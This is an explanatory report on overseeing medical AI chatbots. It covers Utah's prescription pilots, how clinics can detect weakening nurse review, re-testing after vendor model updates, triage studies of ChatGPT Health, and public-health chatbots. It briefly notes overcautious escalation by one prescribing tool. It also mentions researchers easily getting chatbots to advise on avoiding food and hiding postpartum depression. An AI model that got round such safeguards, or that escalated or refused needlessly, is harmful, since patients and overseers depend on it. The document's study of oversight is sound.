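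In the New England Journal of Medicine, Sara Gerke and colleagues questioned whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem, according to an extract in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. The pilot's stated purpose is to help people who fail to take their medicines. Some of them have run out and cannot get an appointment, but others forget or have stopped because of side effects or cost, and faster renewal would do little for them. Public Citizen cites Gerke and colleagues for the view that professionals are better suited than software to monitoring treatment and adjusting doses. Doctronic's software cannot adjust doses, but someone still has to notice when a dose needs adjusting.

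Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, was less hostile in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, which Stanford Health Policy summarises in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She thought the pilot had meaningful safeguards and deserved thoughtful analysis, given the shortage of doctors in rural areas. But she found little information about how well the software performed and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

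In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for a common licensing standard for medical AI instead of agreements negotiated one company at a time. The three pilots' different thresholds partly support his argument, because neither the harm involved nor the number of cases obviously explains why one company needs 95% agreement, another needs 98%, and a third has no stated figure.

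The state has acted on several of these criticisms. It began an independent evaluation of Doctronic, and Mello is now one of its advisers. Outside evaluators will review new proposals, and a Board working group meets regularly with OAIP. The Board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it now sees proposals before work on them starts, which is probably more useful.

### Signs that review is weakening

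Utah's companies report monthly on approvals, refusals, agreement and complaints. A clinic needs those figures too, but it cannot tell from them whether its reviewers are still reading what they review. It can check that by watching what the reviewers do.

The override rate is the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change in substance. It can fall because the chatbot has improved or because nurses have stopped checking carefully, and the planted errors described earlier can help show which. If overrides fall while nurses still catch planted errors as often as before, the drafts have probably improved, and the clinic can consider less review. If nurses also catch fewer planted errors, they need shorter shifts at the task, fewer drafts or a different method of checking. A rise in overrides after an update suggests that the drafts have become worse, unless a new nurse prefers different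 wording. An optional one-tap label, such as "wrong fact", "something missing" or "style", would help distinguish these causes while keeping rejection quick.

Drift towards total agreement is easiest to see against a baseline. If nurses normally change the substance of 5% of the 350 medicine drafts each week, that is 17 or 18 drafts. By chance alone, the number would fall to eight or fewer in only about one week in 100. The clinic could therefore run a test with planted errors whenever that happens, and expect a false alarm about once every two years. It should also look at individual reviewers, because the average can look normal even when one nurse approves everything.

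Review time gives an earlier warning. A 150-word reply takes nearly 40 seconds to read at a normal pace, not counting time to check the patient's record. A nurse who approves it in six seconds hasn't read it. One draft left open during a phone call can hide dozens of hasty approvals in the average, so the clinic should count approvals that were too fast for reading. Nurses who know about the measure could leave drafts open while they do something else. The measure works best as a sign that the workload is too high, and the clinic will get more accurate figures if managers use it that way.

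A clinic should also track how often the chatbot escalates and how often nurses consider the escalation necessary. Doctronic will be tempted to make its software escalate less often because of its 31% rate of overcautious escalations. OAIP has said it is in no hurry for that, with good reason. Only unnecessary escalations annoy staff, but any change that reduces them may also reduce necessary ones.

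### Testing again after an update

Evidence about one version of a chatbot applies to the next version only if the two behave alike. Doctronic's agreement allows for regular updates and lets the company use clinical outcomes to train the software, but it does not restart the count of 250 when the software changes. The company could therefore complete the first stage with one model and begin the second with another. This is the simplest form of Mello's scope creep, and a sentence in the agreement requiring the count to restart after each change would prevent it.

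Restarting review from scratch after every small change would be wasteful and might discourage companies from fixing faults. It takes less work to save several hundred old messages with agreed answers and run both the old and new versions of the chatbot on them. If the clinic has 500 saved messages and the versions differ in substance on 20, a nurse needs to read only those 20 pairs and mark which answer was better. The saved set should contain many of the dangerous cases, including those that earlier versions got wrong.

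Even if the new version introduces no new serious errors in 500 messages, it could still introduce them in up to 0.6% of messages, six times the clinic's limit. After a change of model, the clinic should therefore resume pre-release review of any replies that now go out automatically, until it has enough new cases. A correction to the clinic's opening hours would need only a quick check.

The vendor may change the chatbot without announcing it. The clinic can ask for a fixed version and advance notice in its contract, and it can run the same 50 test messages every night. Chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next, so a program would have to compare the substance of the answers, such as the drug, the dose and the advice on when to seek help. If several answers suddenly differed, the clinic would have reason to call the vendor before the morning's messages arrive.

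### Monitoring abilities across tasks

A large hospital may use one model for discharge summaries, referral letters, patient messages and dozens of other jobs. Monitoring each use separately takes a lot of work, and staff in one department may not hear about errors in another. Kellogg and colleagues (2026) propose "capability-based monitoring", which tracks the abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, reasoning, translating and following safety rules.

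If the model starts to leave allergies out of discharge summaries, it may well leave them out of referral letters too. A hospital that tracked summarising as an ability, rather than monitoring each task separately, could warn everyone who relies on the model for summarising after finding the fault once.

Pooling cases across departments also helps detect rare errors. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 summaries and ten departments each review 250, each department has a 78% chance of never seeing it. If they combine their 2,500 cases, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 8%.

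The calculation assumes that the fault is equally common in all ten departments. A model may summarise short clinic letters well but a 90-page hospital record badly, and the combined error rate would then be too high for the letters and too low for the record. Harm also differs between tasks, as the earlier allergy example showed. Capability-based monitoring is still a proposal, and it makes more sense as an addition to task-by-task checks than as a replacement. A hospital could begin by using the same categories of error in every department, so that the reports can be combined.

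### Triggers for the example clinic

The clinic can now write down when it will restore review. It releases routine appointment replies automatically and checks 10% of them, while nurses review every reply about medicines. It allows up to ten errors per 1,000 appointment replies. If the chatbot were just meeting that limit, a four-week sample of 240 would contain two or three errors on average, and seven or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

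| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven or more errors in a four-week sample of appointment replies | Nurses review all appointment replies before release |
| An automatic reply overlooks a possible emergency | Automatic replies stop the same day, and staff check recent messages for similar cases |
| Eight or fewer substantive changes to medicine drafts in a week | A test with planted errors within a week |
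| Nurses catch too few planted errors to meet the limit | Nurses write replies about medicines themselves until the clinic finds a remedy |
| The vendor changes the model | The saved messages are run again, and automatic replies return to review before release |
| Nobody is available to take escalated messages | The portal tells patients to telephone |

These numbers are illustrative, and the clinic would adjust them to its own results. The clinic can restore review at once, but needs new evidence and someone's approval to reduce it again. A false alarm takes staff some hours of reading, whereas a slow response could leave a dangerous fault in place for weeks. The clinic also has to name the person who can act on each trigger, including at night.

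Restoring review takes staff. If a company issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians spend three minutes on each one they check, reviewing a 10% sample takes ten hours a month and full review takes 100. A company that let its reviewers go when it reached the sampling stage could not return to full review immediately, even if its agreement required it. It would need physicians on call, a limit on the number of patients it accepts, or a rule that prescriptions wait until a physician can review them.

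## Chatbots that patients use without a clinician

The example clinic can have a nurse check its chatbot's answers before patients see them, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash gets the answer directly and may act on it before any clinician knows about the question.

More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). If each person asked one question and a reviewer spent one minute checking each answer before it was sent, OpenAI would need about 120,000 full-time reviewers. Users would have to wait, and the reviewers would know only what users had typed. Checking every answer after it was sent would take just as many people.

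OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026 and announced a dedicated space for sharing medical records in July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). Its terms still, in effect, leave users to check the output themselves. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that, under these terms, OpenAI's services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition, and users should not rely on the output as a sole source.

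### Whether users can do the checking

Users have some of what the van de Sande commentary says a reviewer needs. They usually have time, they are free to ignore the chatbot, and they can call a doctor. But most of them lack knowledge of medicine and of the errors the chatbot tends to make.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with laypeople mentioned earlier, tested how much this matters. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to assess as though they were the patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or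 whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios and no human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did significantly worse than the control group at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing an action, though the paper's summary describes both results as no better than the control group's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', which is roughly the difference between 46% and 33%.

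Information got lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and in only seven of those did the user mention more symptoms later. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but around half of the people who saw one left it out of their answer. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

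The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list of relevant conditions. Of the conditions that users then put in their answers, 38.7% were on the list. This comparison is a fairly direct measure of how well users review a chatbot's suggestions, and a reviewer who could tell good suggestions from bad ones would have raised the share well above 38.7%.

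The three models are now old, and current chatbots ask more questions, which may recover some of the missing facts. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also fairly object that participants were relaying somebody else's symptoms, though frightened patients might not describe their own any better. Developers cannot settle these questions by simulating patients. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on the individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

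Chatbots give little help to users who try to check their answers. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* describes a BMJ Open audit of five popular chatbots. The researchers judged about half of the answers problematic and almost a fifth highly problematic. No chatbot produced a complete and accurate list of references for any question.

Users decide what to do, so better-informed users are safer. But users, like the VA's doctors, see only their own cases, and they can't correct bad advice the chatbot gives others. If the user counted as the overseer, the maker of any product with a disclaimer could claim human oversight.

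### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health gave 960 responses and had to pick one of four levels of urgency in each.

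In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor and none to an emergency department.

The 52% figure may not apply to emergencies in general, because all 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to struggle with patients who are still stable but getting worse. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign of failing breathing but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

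OpenAI objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that the product is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at that stage.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found some support for this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six other models the basic versions of the same cases. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses to the original exam-style prompt. They did so in 50% of responses when the case was in a patient's words and they could answer freely, and in 21% when they had to answer the patient-style message with a single letter.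 In every free-text error, the model recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as "within 24–48 hours" because it was not "go now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report.

The 52% figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, but OpenAI's objection doesn't show that the product is safe. "Same day" may be too late for someone whose inhaler has stopped working, and follow-up questions help only if the user answers them well. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would do worse than the study's tidy cases because they leave things out. Neither study involved a real user, so a trial like Bean's with the current product would be the best way to find out how it performs with them.

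Newer models still miss some emergencies. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven.

### Harm that leaves no record

Tests with invented cases can reveal a weakness, but they can't show how many people have been harmed. In one well-documented injury, a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). His blood tests contained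 clues to bromide poisoning, but doctors could make sense of them only after learning what he had been eating.

His doctors published the case as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish whether the chatbot had recommended bromide as food or mentioned it as a chemical substitute for some other purpose, and the two answers would need different corrections.

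DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this case in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, which was published in Nature Health, according to Digital Trends' October 2026 article *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem*. They point out that a doctor's advice is recorded in the chart, a harmful drug generates a report to a regulator, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view, whereas a chatbot's advice usually leaves nothing that a clinician, regulator or researcher can examine. The user may not complain either, because someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect the conversation with a diagnosis that comes months too late.

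The paper makes an argument without new data, and its reasoning implies that nobody can yet say how common these harms are. It somewhat overstates how secret the conversations are, since many users can open their old ones. But a confused or unconscious patient can't do that, and a doctor who doesn't know about the chatbot won't ask. The paper is still right that an absence of reported injuries is very weak evidence that a consumer chatbot is safe.

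### What can replace review of each answer

Companies and regulators have six main substitutes for oversight by a clinician. Each counts as human oversight only if named people carry it out or act on the results. Otherwise it is a safeguard, which may still prevent a lot of harm.

| Measure | As a safeguard | As human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on answers | The software refuses or restricts some topics | A named person checks what gets through and changes the limits |
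| Emergency detection | The software recognises danger and shows a warning | Not by itself, since no person takes part |
| Handover | The chatbot displays a telephone number | A person on duty takes the case and replies |
| Review of samples | The company collects quality statistics | Reviewers can have a fault corrected or a feature withdrawn |
| Harm reporting | Users can send complaints | A named person investigates and has to act |
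| Outside audit | Researchers publish test results | Auditors see real use, and the company must respond to their findings |

Limits on what chatbots will answer are the cheapest measure, but companies apply them loosely. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI changed its usage policies in November 2025 to retreat from medical advice. Two months later it launched ChatGPT Health. In the BMJ Open audit, the five chatbots refused only two questions. DeVerna and colleagues propose a middle course, in which chatbots treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answer them only from sources that medical societies have vetted. This would probably have helped the man with the bromide, but it would do less for the asthma patient, whose chatbot had the relevant facts and assessed them incorrectly.

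People can rely on a chatbot's emergency detection only if it is consistent. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old patient who described suicidal thoughts that included a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood results. Across 14 versions of seven such cases, it appeared for only four. A company could find this fault quickly by running the same case with irrelevant details added.

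Reviewers who read only a sample of conversations can't catch most individual errors at this scale. If one conversation in 100,000 contained dangerous advice, roughly 400 people a day would receive it. Reviewers would need to read about 300,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. They would find more cases by choosing conversations about chest pain, overdoses or stopping a medicine. The company would also have to tell users that reviewers may read what they write about their health, and remove names before the review.

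DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations with chatbots, so that they can show them to a doctor. They also want reports of harm pooled and investigated, as regulators do with drug reactions. Emergency doctors could ask about chatbots when they ask about medicines and supplements. A report would need to include the conversation, the date and the model version for the company to reproduce the fault. Reports would still miss people who never link their illness to the chatbot's advice.

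Mourão and Juliasse's charter for a hospital triage chatbot makes a single serious under-triage event grounds for suspension. That rule is sensible for one hospital, but under it a product with 40 million daily users would probably never stay in service for long. Its operator needs a different rule, such as blocking answers on the affected subject within hours and withdrawing the product if the error rate passes a published limit.

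Outside researchers have so far had only the same access to these chatbots as ordinary users. The Mount Sinai team entered its 960 prompts on the website over three days and had no access to real conversations. Its results apply to the product as it was that January. Stanford SPIRALS calls for independent evaluators and for developers to give auditors access to mental-health chatbots. DeVerna and colleagues warn that a legal right of access may not be enough, because very large online platforms in the European Union are already required to provide access and compliance has been poor. An audit of triage should also include several question formats, because the format substantially changed Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results.

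### When the alternative is no care

Restricting these chatbots can also hurt people. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and about 580,000 messages a week come from places far from a hospital, according to DHInsights (2026). In a 2026 US survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65% of people who used AI for health advice said that wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Fortune expects more Americans to turn to chatbots after the end of insurance subsidies left millions without coverage. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Axios that it would be a "tremendous mistake" to conclude that nobody should have access to chatbots for mental health.

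This is a good argument against banning health advice from chatbots, but not against detecting emergencies, collecting reports or admitting auditors, because none of these takes the chatbot away from anyone. People with no doctor arguably need these safeguards most, since nobody else will catch the chatbot's errors. DeVerna and colleagues add that chatbots' answers are substantially less accurate in other languages than in English, so the people with the fewest alternatives may also get the worst advice.

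Excessive caution also harms the poorest patients most. An unnecessary appointment is an inconvenience for an insured patient, but an uninsured patient may face a large bill and then ignore the next warning. A company that justifies its chatbot by saying that users lack other care should ask a sample of them what they would have done without it, and follow up later to find out what they did.

### Harm that builds up in mental health

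Mental-health chatbots are the hardest to oversee, because a reviewer might approve each reply on its own even when the conversations as a whole are making someone worse. A chatbot might comfort a lonely man every evening until he stops seeing his friends, or agree a little more each week with a woman's belief that her neighbours are watching her.

Much of the available evidence concerns suicide and other emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 invented cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by advising help within 24 to 48 hours, but 97% of all wrong answers advised more urgent care than the case needed. Each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, which few people in a crisis would write.

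Researchers at Northeastern University found that companies had improved how their chatbots handle suicide and self-harm but had not extended the same protections to most other conditions. With little effort, the researchers got eight popular chatbots to give advice on avoiding food and on hiding postpartum depression from doctors.

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose modelling oversight on clinical supervision. Human therapists regularly discuss their cases with a supervisor, who looks for gradual drift, keeps records and can escalate a dangerous case. Williams and colleagues want chatbots to have an equivalent system that tracks how a user's conversations change over weeks, checks for growing dependence or reinforced delusions, and has set routes for escalation and for reporting harm. They also want developers to specify clinical values in advance and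 train the model on them, because commercial pressure favours keeping users talking, while good therapy sometimes requires disagreeing with them.

The proposal rightly calls for reviewing each user's history rather than single messages, but it is untested and would take many hours if people did the reading. A clinician who spent half an hour on each history would need 5,000 hours to review a service's 10,000 regular users once. Software could select the 1% with the most worrying changes, such as longer sessions at night or fewer mentions of other people, and the clinician could read those 100 histories in 50 hours. The clinician would also need to read a random sample to see what the software misses.

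Tracking the conversations with software alone would be a safeguard. It becomes human supervision when a named clinician reads the histories and can change how the chatbot responds to a user or take it offline. Tracking reduces users' privacy considerably, because the company has to keep and analyse months of intimate conversation. Users should know before they start that a clinician may read what the company keeps, and they should be able to see it themselves.

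### What a crisis handover must specify

MedCity News (2025) describes the death by suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, who had repeatedly told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone but could not alert anyone itself, and her parents found the conversations after her death. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her, but the case shows that a chatbot can advise a person to seek help without ensuring that anyone offers it.

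Showing a patient a telephone number is a useful safeguard, but it leaves the call to the person least able to make it. It is not a handover, because nobody else knows that there is a case. A service that promises a handover has to decide at least the following.

1. The trigger. It should include psychosis, mania, severe confusion and danger to others as well as suicidal intent. In Weilnhammer's study, chatbots often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly, then chose a less urgent level because the person was not suicidal or violent. Low confidence is a poor trigger here too, since the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies.
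2. The recipient, meaning a staffed post with someone on duty at night and on holidays. The service must also know which country the user is in. One chatbot in Bean's experiment gave part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK.
3. The deadline, in minutes on the clock. A service might require a person to reply within two minutes when someone is in immediate danger.
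4. The information that goes with the case, so that the user does not have to explain everything again.
5. Consent. The user should learn at the start when the service will contact someone without permission, and whom.
6. What the chatbot does in the meantime. It should stay in the conversation and keep to replies that clinicians have prepared for this purpose.
7. The fallback if nobody answers, such as a second team or the emergency services.
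8. The record of when a person took over and what happened next, which the service needs in order to test whether the handover works.

Contacting the police or a relative automatically would be a mistake in most cases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in immediate danger, and the software detects 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would raise 1,089 alerts, of which only one in 12 would be real. Unexpected police visits could harm the other 999 people and lead users to hide their thoughts. A trained person who joins the conversation first can find out which alerts are real, with far less harm to people who are safe.

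Staffing is an obstacle, but the number of people needed is not unreasonable. Medical Economics cites an estimate that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each needed 15 minutes with a trained person, the work would take about 3,700 full-time staff, compared with 120,000 to read every health answer. Local services would also need capacity for the people those staff refer. US states have begun to regulate chatbots, and the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts 16 new laws in 2026. A service can write and rehearse its procedure for handing users to a person without waiting for a law. Before launch, it can have actors play users in crisis at three in the morning and time how long a person takes to answer.

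## Public-health uses

In the literature that Haltaufderheide and Ranisch reviewed, some researchers proposed using language models to write campaign messages, watch news and social media for signs of outbreaks, and give people in poor countries health information at little or no cost. Others feared misuse, since the same tools can produce persuasive false messages in bulk. De Angelis and colleagues warned of an "AI-driven infodemic", a flood of unreliable information that disorients people and may lead them to act dangerously. A health agency can't stop other people from publishing falsehoods, but it can oversee its own chatbot to avoid adding to them.

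Most of these uses were proposals, and there is still little evidence from practice. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for accounts of AI being used in public-health practice in high-income countries, excluding work on outbreaks, and found eight.

### What changes when the output reaches a population

An error in a campaign text reaches everyone on the mailing list, but the harm may be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 2,400 people a year to delay a vaccine, and the delay raises each person's chance of falling ill by one in 10,000. That would cause about one extra illness every four years, which nobody is likely to trace to the chatbot. An agency therefore can't rely on reports of harm to find errors and has to check the chatbot's output directly.

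Official advice also changes, and during an outbreak a correct answer can become wrong within days. Even slower changes cause trouble, because old advice stays online. Japan, for example, suspended its active recommendation of the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, from 2013 to 2021 (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Japanese-Language AI Agent System for Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Infoveillance and Public Communication*). A model trained on Japanese text from those years will have learned a lot of outdated advice.

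Finally, nobody at the agency is the user's clinician. A nurse who finds a mistake in a reply can call the patient, but an agency often doesn't know who received the wrong answer. The agency then has to publish a correction where those users are likely to see it, such as on the chatbot's opening screen.

### Writing health messages

Campaign messages are the easiest of these outputs to oversee, because staff can approve the text once, before anyone receives it. If three people each spend an hour reviewing a 200-word message for two million households, the review takes only three hours of staff time, so there is no good reason to replace it with sampling.

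Three people should review each public-health message. One should be a specialist who compares every factual statement with current guidance. Another should come from the intended audience, because a factually correct sentence can still mislead readers. The third should be the official who approves the message and sets a date after which staff must check it again. Any later change, including a translation or a shorter version for text messages, needs new approval.

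Personalised campaigns are harder to check. A campaign with versions for 20 groups in eight languages has 160 texts, which would take 40 hours to check at 15 minutes each. If a model wrote a new message for each household, nobody could approve them all. The agency can instead approve a template and a list of permitted inserts, such as the name of the nearest clinic.

An agency should also ask whether it needs a chatbot at all, since a fixed text is much easier to check. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* cites trials with mixed results. In Argentina, a two-way chatbot raised COVID-19 vaccination more than a one-way reminder did. In another trial, a language-model chatbot increased people's intention to get the HPV vaccine in the short term but had no lasting advantage over ordinary public-health materials.

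### Answering the public

Older health chatbots chose from a fixed set of answers, so an agency could approve every one. A language model composes its answers, which vary with the user's wording and the earlier conversation. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* gives this as one reason traditional testing works less well for such chatbots. The agency can still approve the sources and the limits on what the chatbot may answer, then read a sample of real conversations to check whether those sources and limits work.

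In April 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) launched S.A.R.A.H., a talking avatar that discussed smoking, diet, stress and similar topics in eight languages. *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines* (Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40,000 people had used it. S.A.R.A.H. was instructed to keep to WHO documents, answer in 45 to 70 words, and decline off-topic questions with a set sentence.

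*WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reports that WHO had programmed the chatbot to avoid questions about specific drugs. Yet it answered one about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, and described the drug as still in clinical trials 15 months after US regulators had approved it. It also failed to give recent WHO figures on hepatitis deaths until the user told it to check WHO's website.

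Abroms and colleagues gave S.A.R.A.H. and two other chatbots 12 questions about quitting smoking, taken from popular Google searches, and scored the answers on nine items drawn from US guidelines and good counselling practice. S.A.R.A.H. met 72.2% of the items. A chatbot that the researchers had built and supplied with two official guides met 50%, and one without any guides met 47.8%. Supplying approved sources therefore made little difference by itself, though 12 questions are too few to be sure. Across the three chatbots, 22% of answers contained misinformation, including recommendations of unproven methods such as hypnosis. Several of the questions asked about those methods, which made this mistake more likely, but the public asks about them too.

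Less is known about what WHO did after the launch. For *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits*, van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) used the chatbot and reviewed its documentation in early 2025, and found no evidence of active monitoring. Users could fill in a general survey but had no clear way to report a harmful answer to a responsible team, and WHO disclaimed responsibility for what the chatbot told them. Staff may have monitored the chatbot without publishing anything about it. Nix reported that governments and researchers could see only what users had volunteered in the survey, so they could not monitor it themselves.

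Harrison and colleagues describe a harsher test, in which Germani and colleagues presented S.A.R.A.H. with ten false health claims. Some of its replies changed the subject instead of correcting the claim, and Germani and colleagues concluded that the chatbot could erode trust in WHO. Ten claims are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, but the worry is reasonable because people who trust an agency may also trust its chatbot. According to WHO's project page, *S.A.R.A.H*, the chatbot was a research prototype and is no longer in active public use.

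### The UK's tests on official guidance

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles infectious diseases and other health threats, has measured how accurately models answer questions about official advice. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) turned 687 UK government documents into PubHealthBench, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The best models scored over 90% without looking anything up. People who were not public-health specialists scored 88% with a search engine and about two minutes per question.

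When the models had to write their own answers, the best score fell to 74%, or 86% on guidance meant for the general public. These lower scores are more relevant to a public chatbot, because its users don't supply a list of answers that includes the right one.

The same team then tested models that could consult the guidance. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software searches the documents for passages that match the question and passes them to the model. Multiple-choice scores rose to about 99%, even for some fairly small models. An agency can also update such a system by replacing a page, without retraining the model, which is a great advantage during an outbreak.

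Written answers were less precise. Most models covered the key points in about nine answers out of ten, but even the best kept strictly to the relevant passage only 64% of the time. Some of the additions may have been correct, since each answer was graded against a single passage rather than the full guidance, but even accurate information can confuse a parent if it applies to a different age group.

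Grading these answers was difficult too. Two experts judged whether 100 of them were factually consistent with the guidance, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A language model graded the full set, and its agreement with the two experts was only 0.06 and 0.17. An agency shouldn't use another model to grade its sample of conversations without first testing that model against experts in a similar way, and its human reviewers will need an answer sheet.

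The models in both studies are now old, and *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found PubHealthBench to be among the easiest of its automatically scored tests. Newer products still differ in accuracy. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions from a government vaccine website. Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT 86%, a difference of about 11 questions.

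### A wrong vaccine interval

Harris and colleagues describe an error that an agency would want to catch. UK guidance allows the MenACWY vaccine, which protects against four groups of meningococcal bacteria, at any interval after the older MenC vaccine. OpenAI's o1 answered that people should ordinarily wait at least 12 months. A teenager who followed that advice could go without protection against three of the groups for a year.

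Suppose an agency's vaccine chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month. It gives advice about doses in 5,000 of them and a wrong dose interval in 200 (0.2% of the total). The table shows how many of the 200 errors different checks would find if reviewers spent a minute on each conversation and recognised every error they read.

| Check | Conversations read | Staff time | Errors found, on average |
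|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample of all conversations | 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 |
| Random sample of dosing answers | 1,000 | 17 hours | 40 |
| All dosing answers | 5,000 | 83 hours | 200 |

The 1% sample would contain no errors in about 13% of months. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians who checked draft replies in Biro's simulation did, they would find none in about half of months. Reading the same number of dosing answers would find 20 times as many errors. Reading every dosing answer would take about half of one person's working month, or nearly three hours a day, and would normally expose the fault on the first day.

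In practice the targeted check would find fewer than 200. If the software that selects dosing answers missed 5% of them and reviewers caught nine errors in ten, they would find 171. The check also covers only dosing, so the agency still needs the random sample to find other problems, such as bad advice about side effects. It should add extra conversations from less common languages, because if only 3,000 of the month's conversations are in Somali, a 1% sample would contain about 30 of them.

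The number of errors reviewers need to find depends on the cause. If all 200 come from one outdated page, staff can trace the fault from a single error and correct it for everyone. Correcting two errors still leaves 198 if the model's mistakes are unrelated.

When conversations are anonymous, reviewing answers after the chatbot sends them helps only later users, because the agency can't send corrections to the original ones. The agency could instead hold dosing answers until a reviewer approves them, since someone asking about a routine booster can usually wait until morning. The chatbot should immediately send anyone asking about rabies vaccine after a dog bite to urgent care, because they can't wait for a review.

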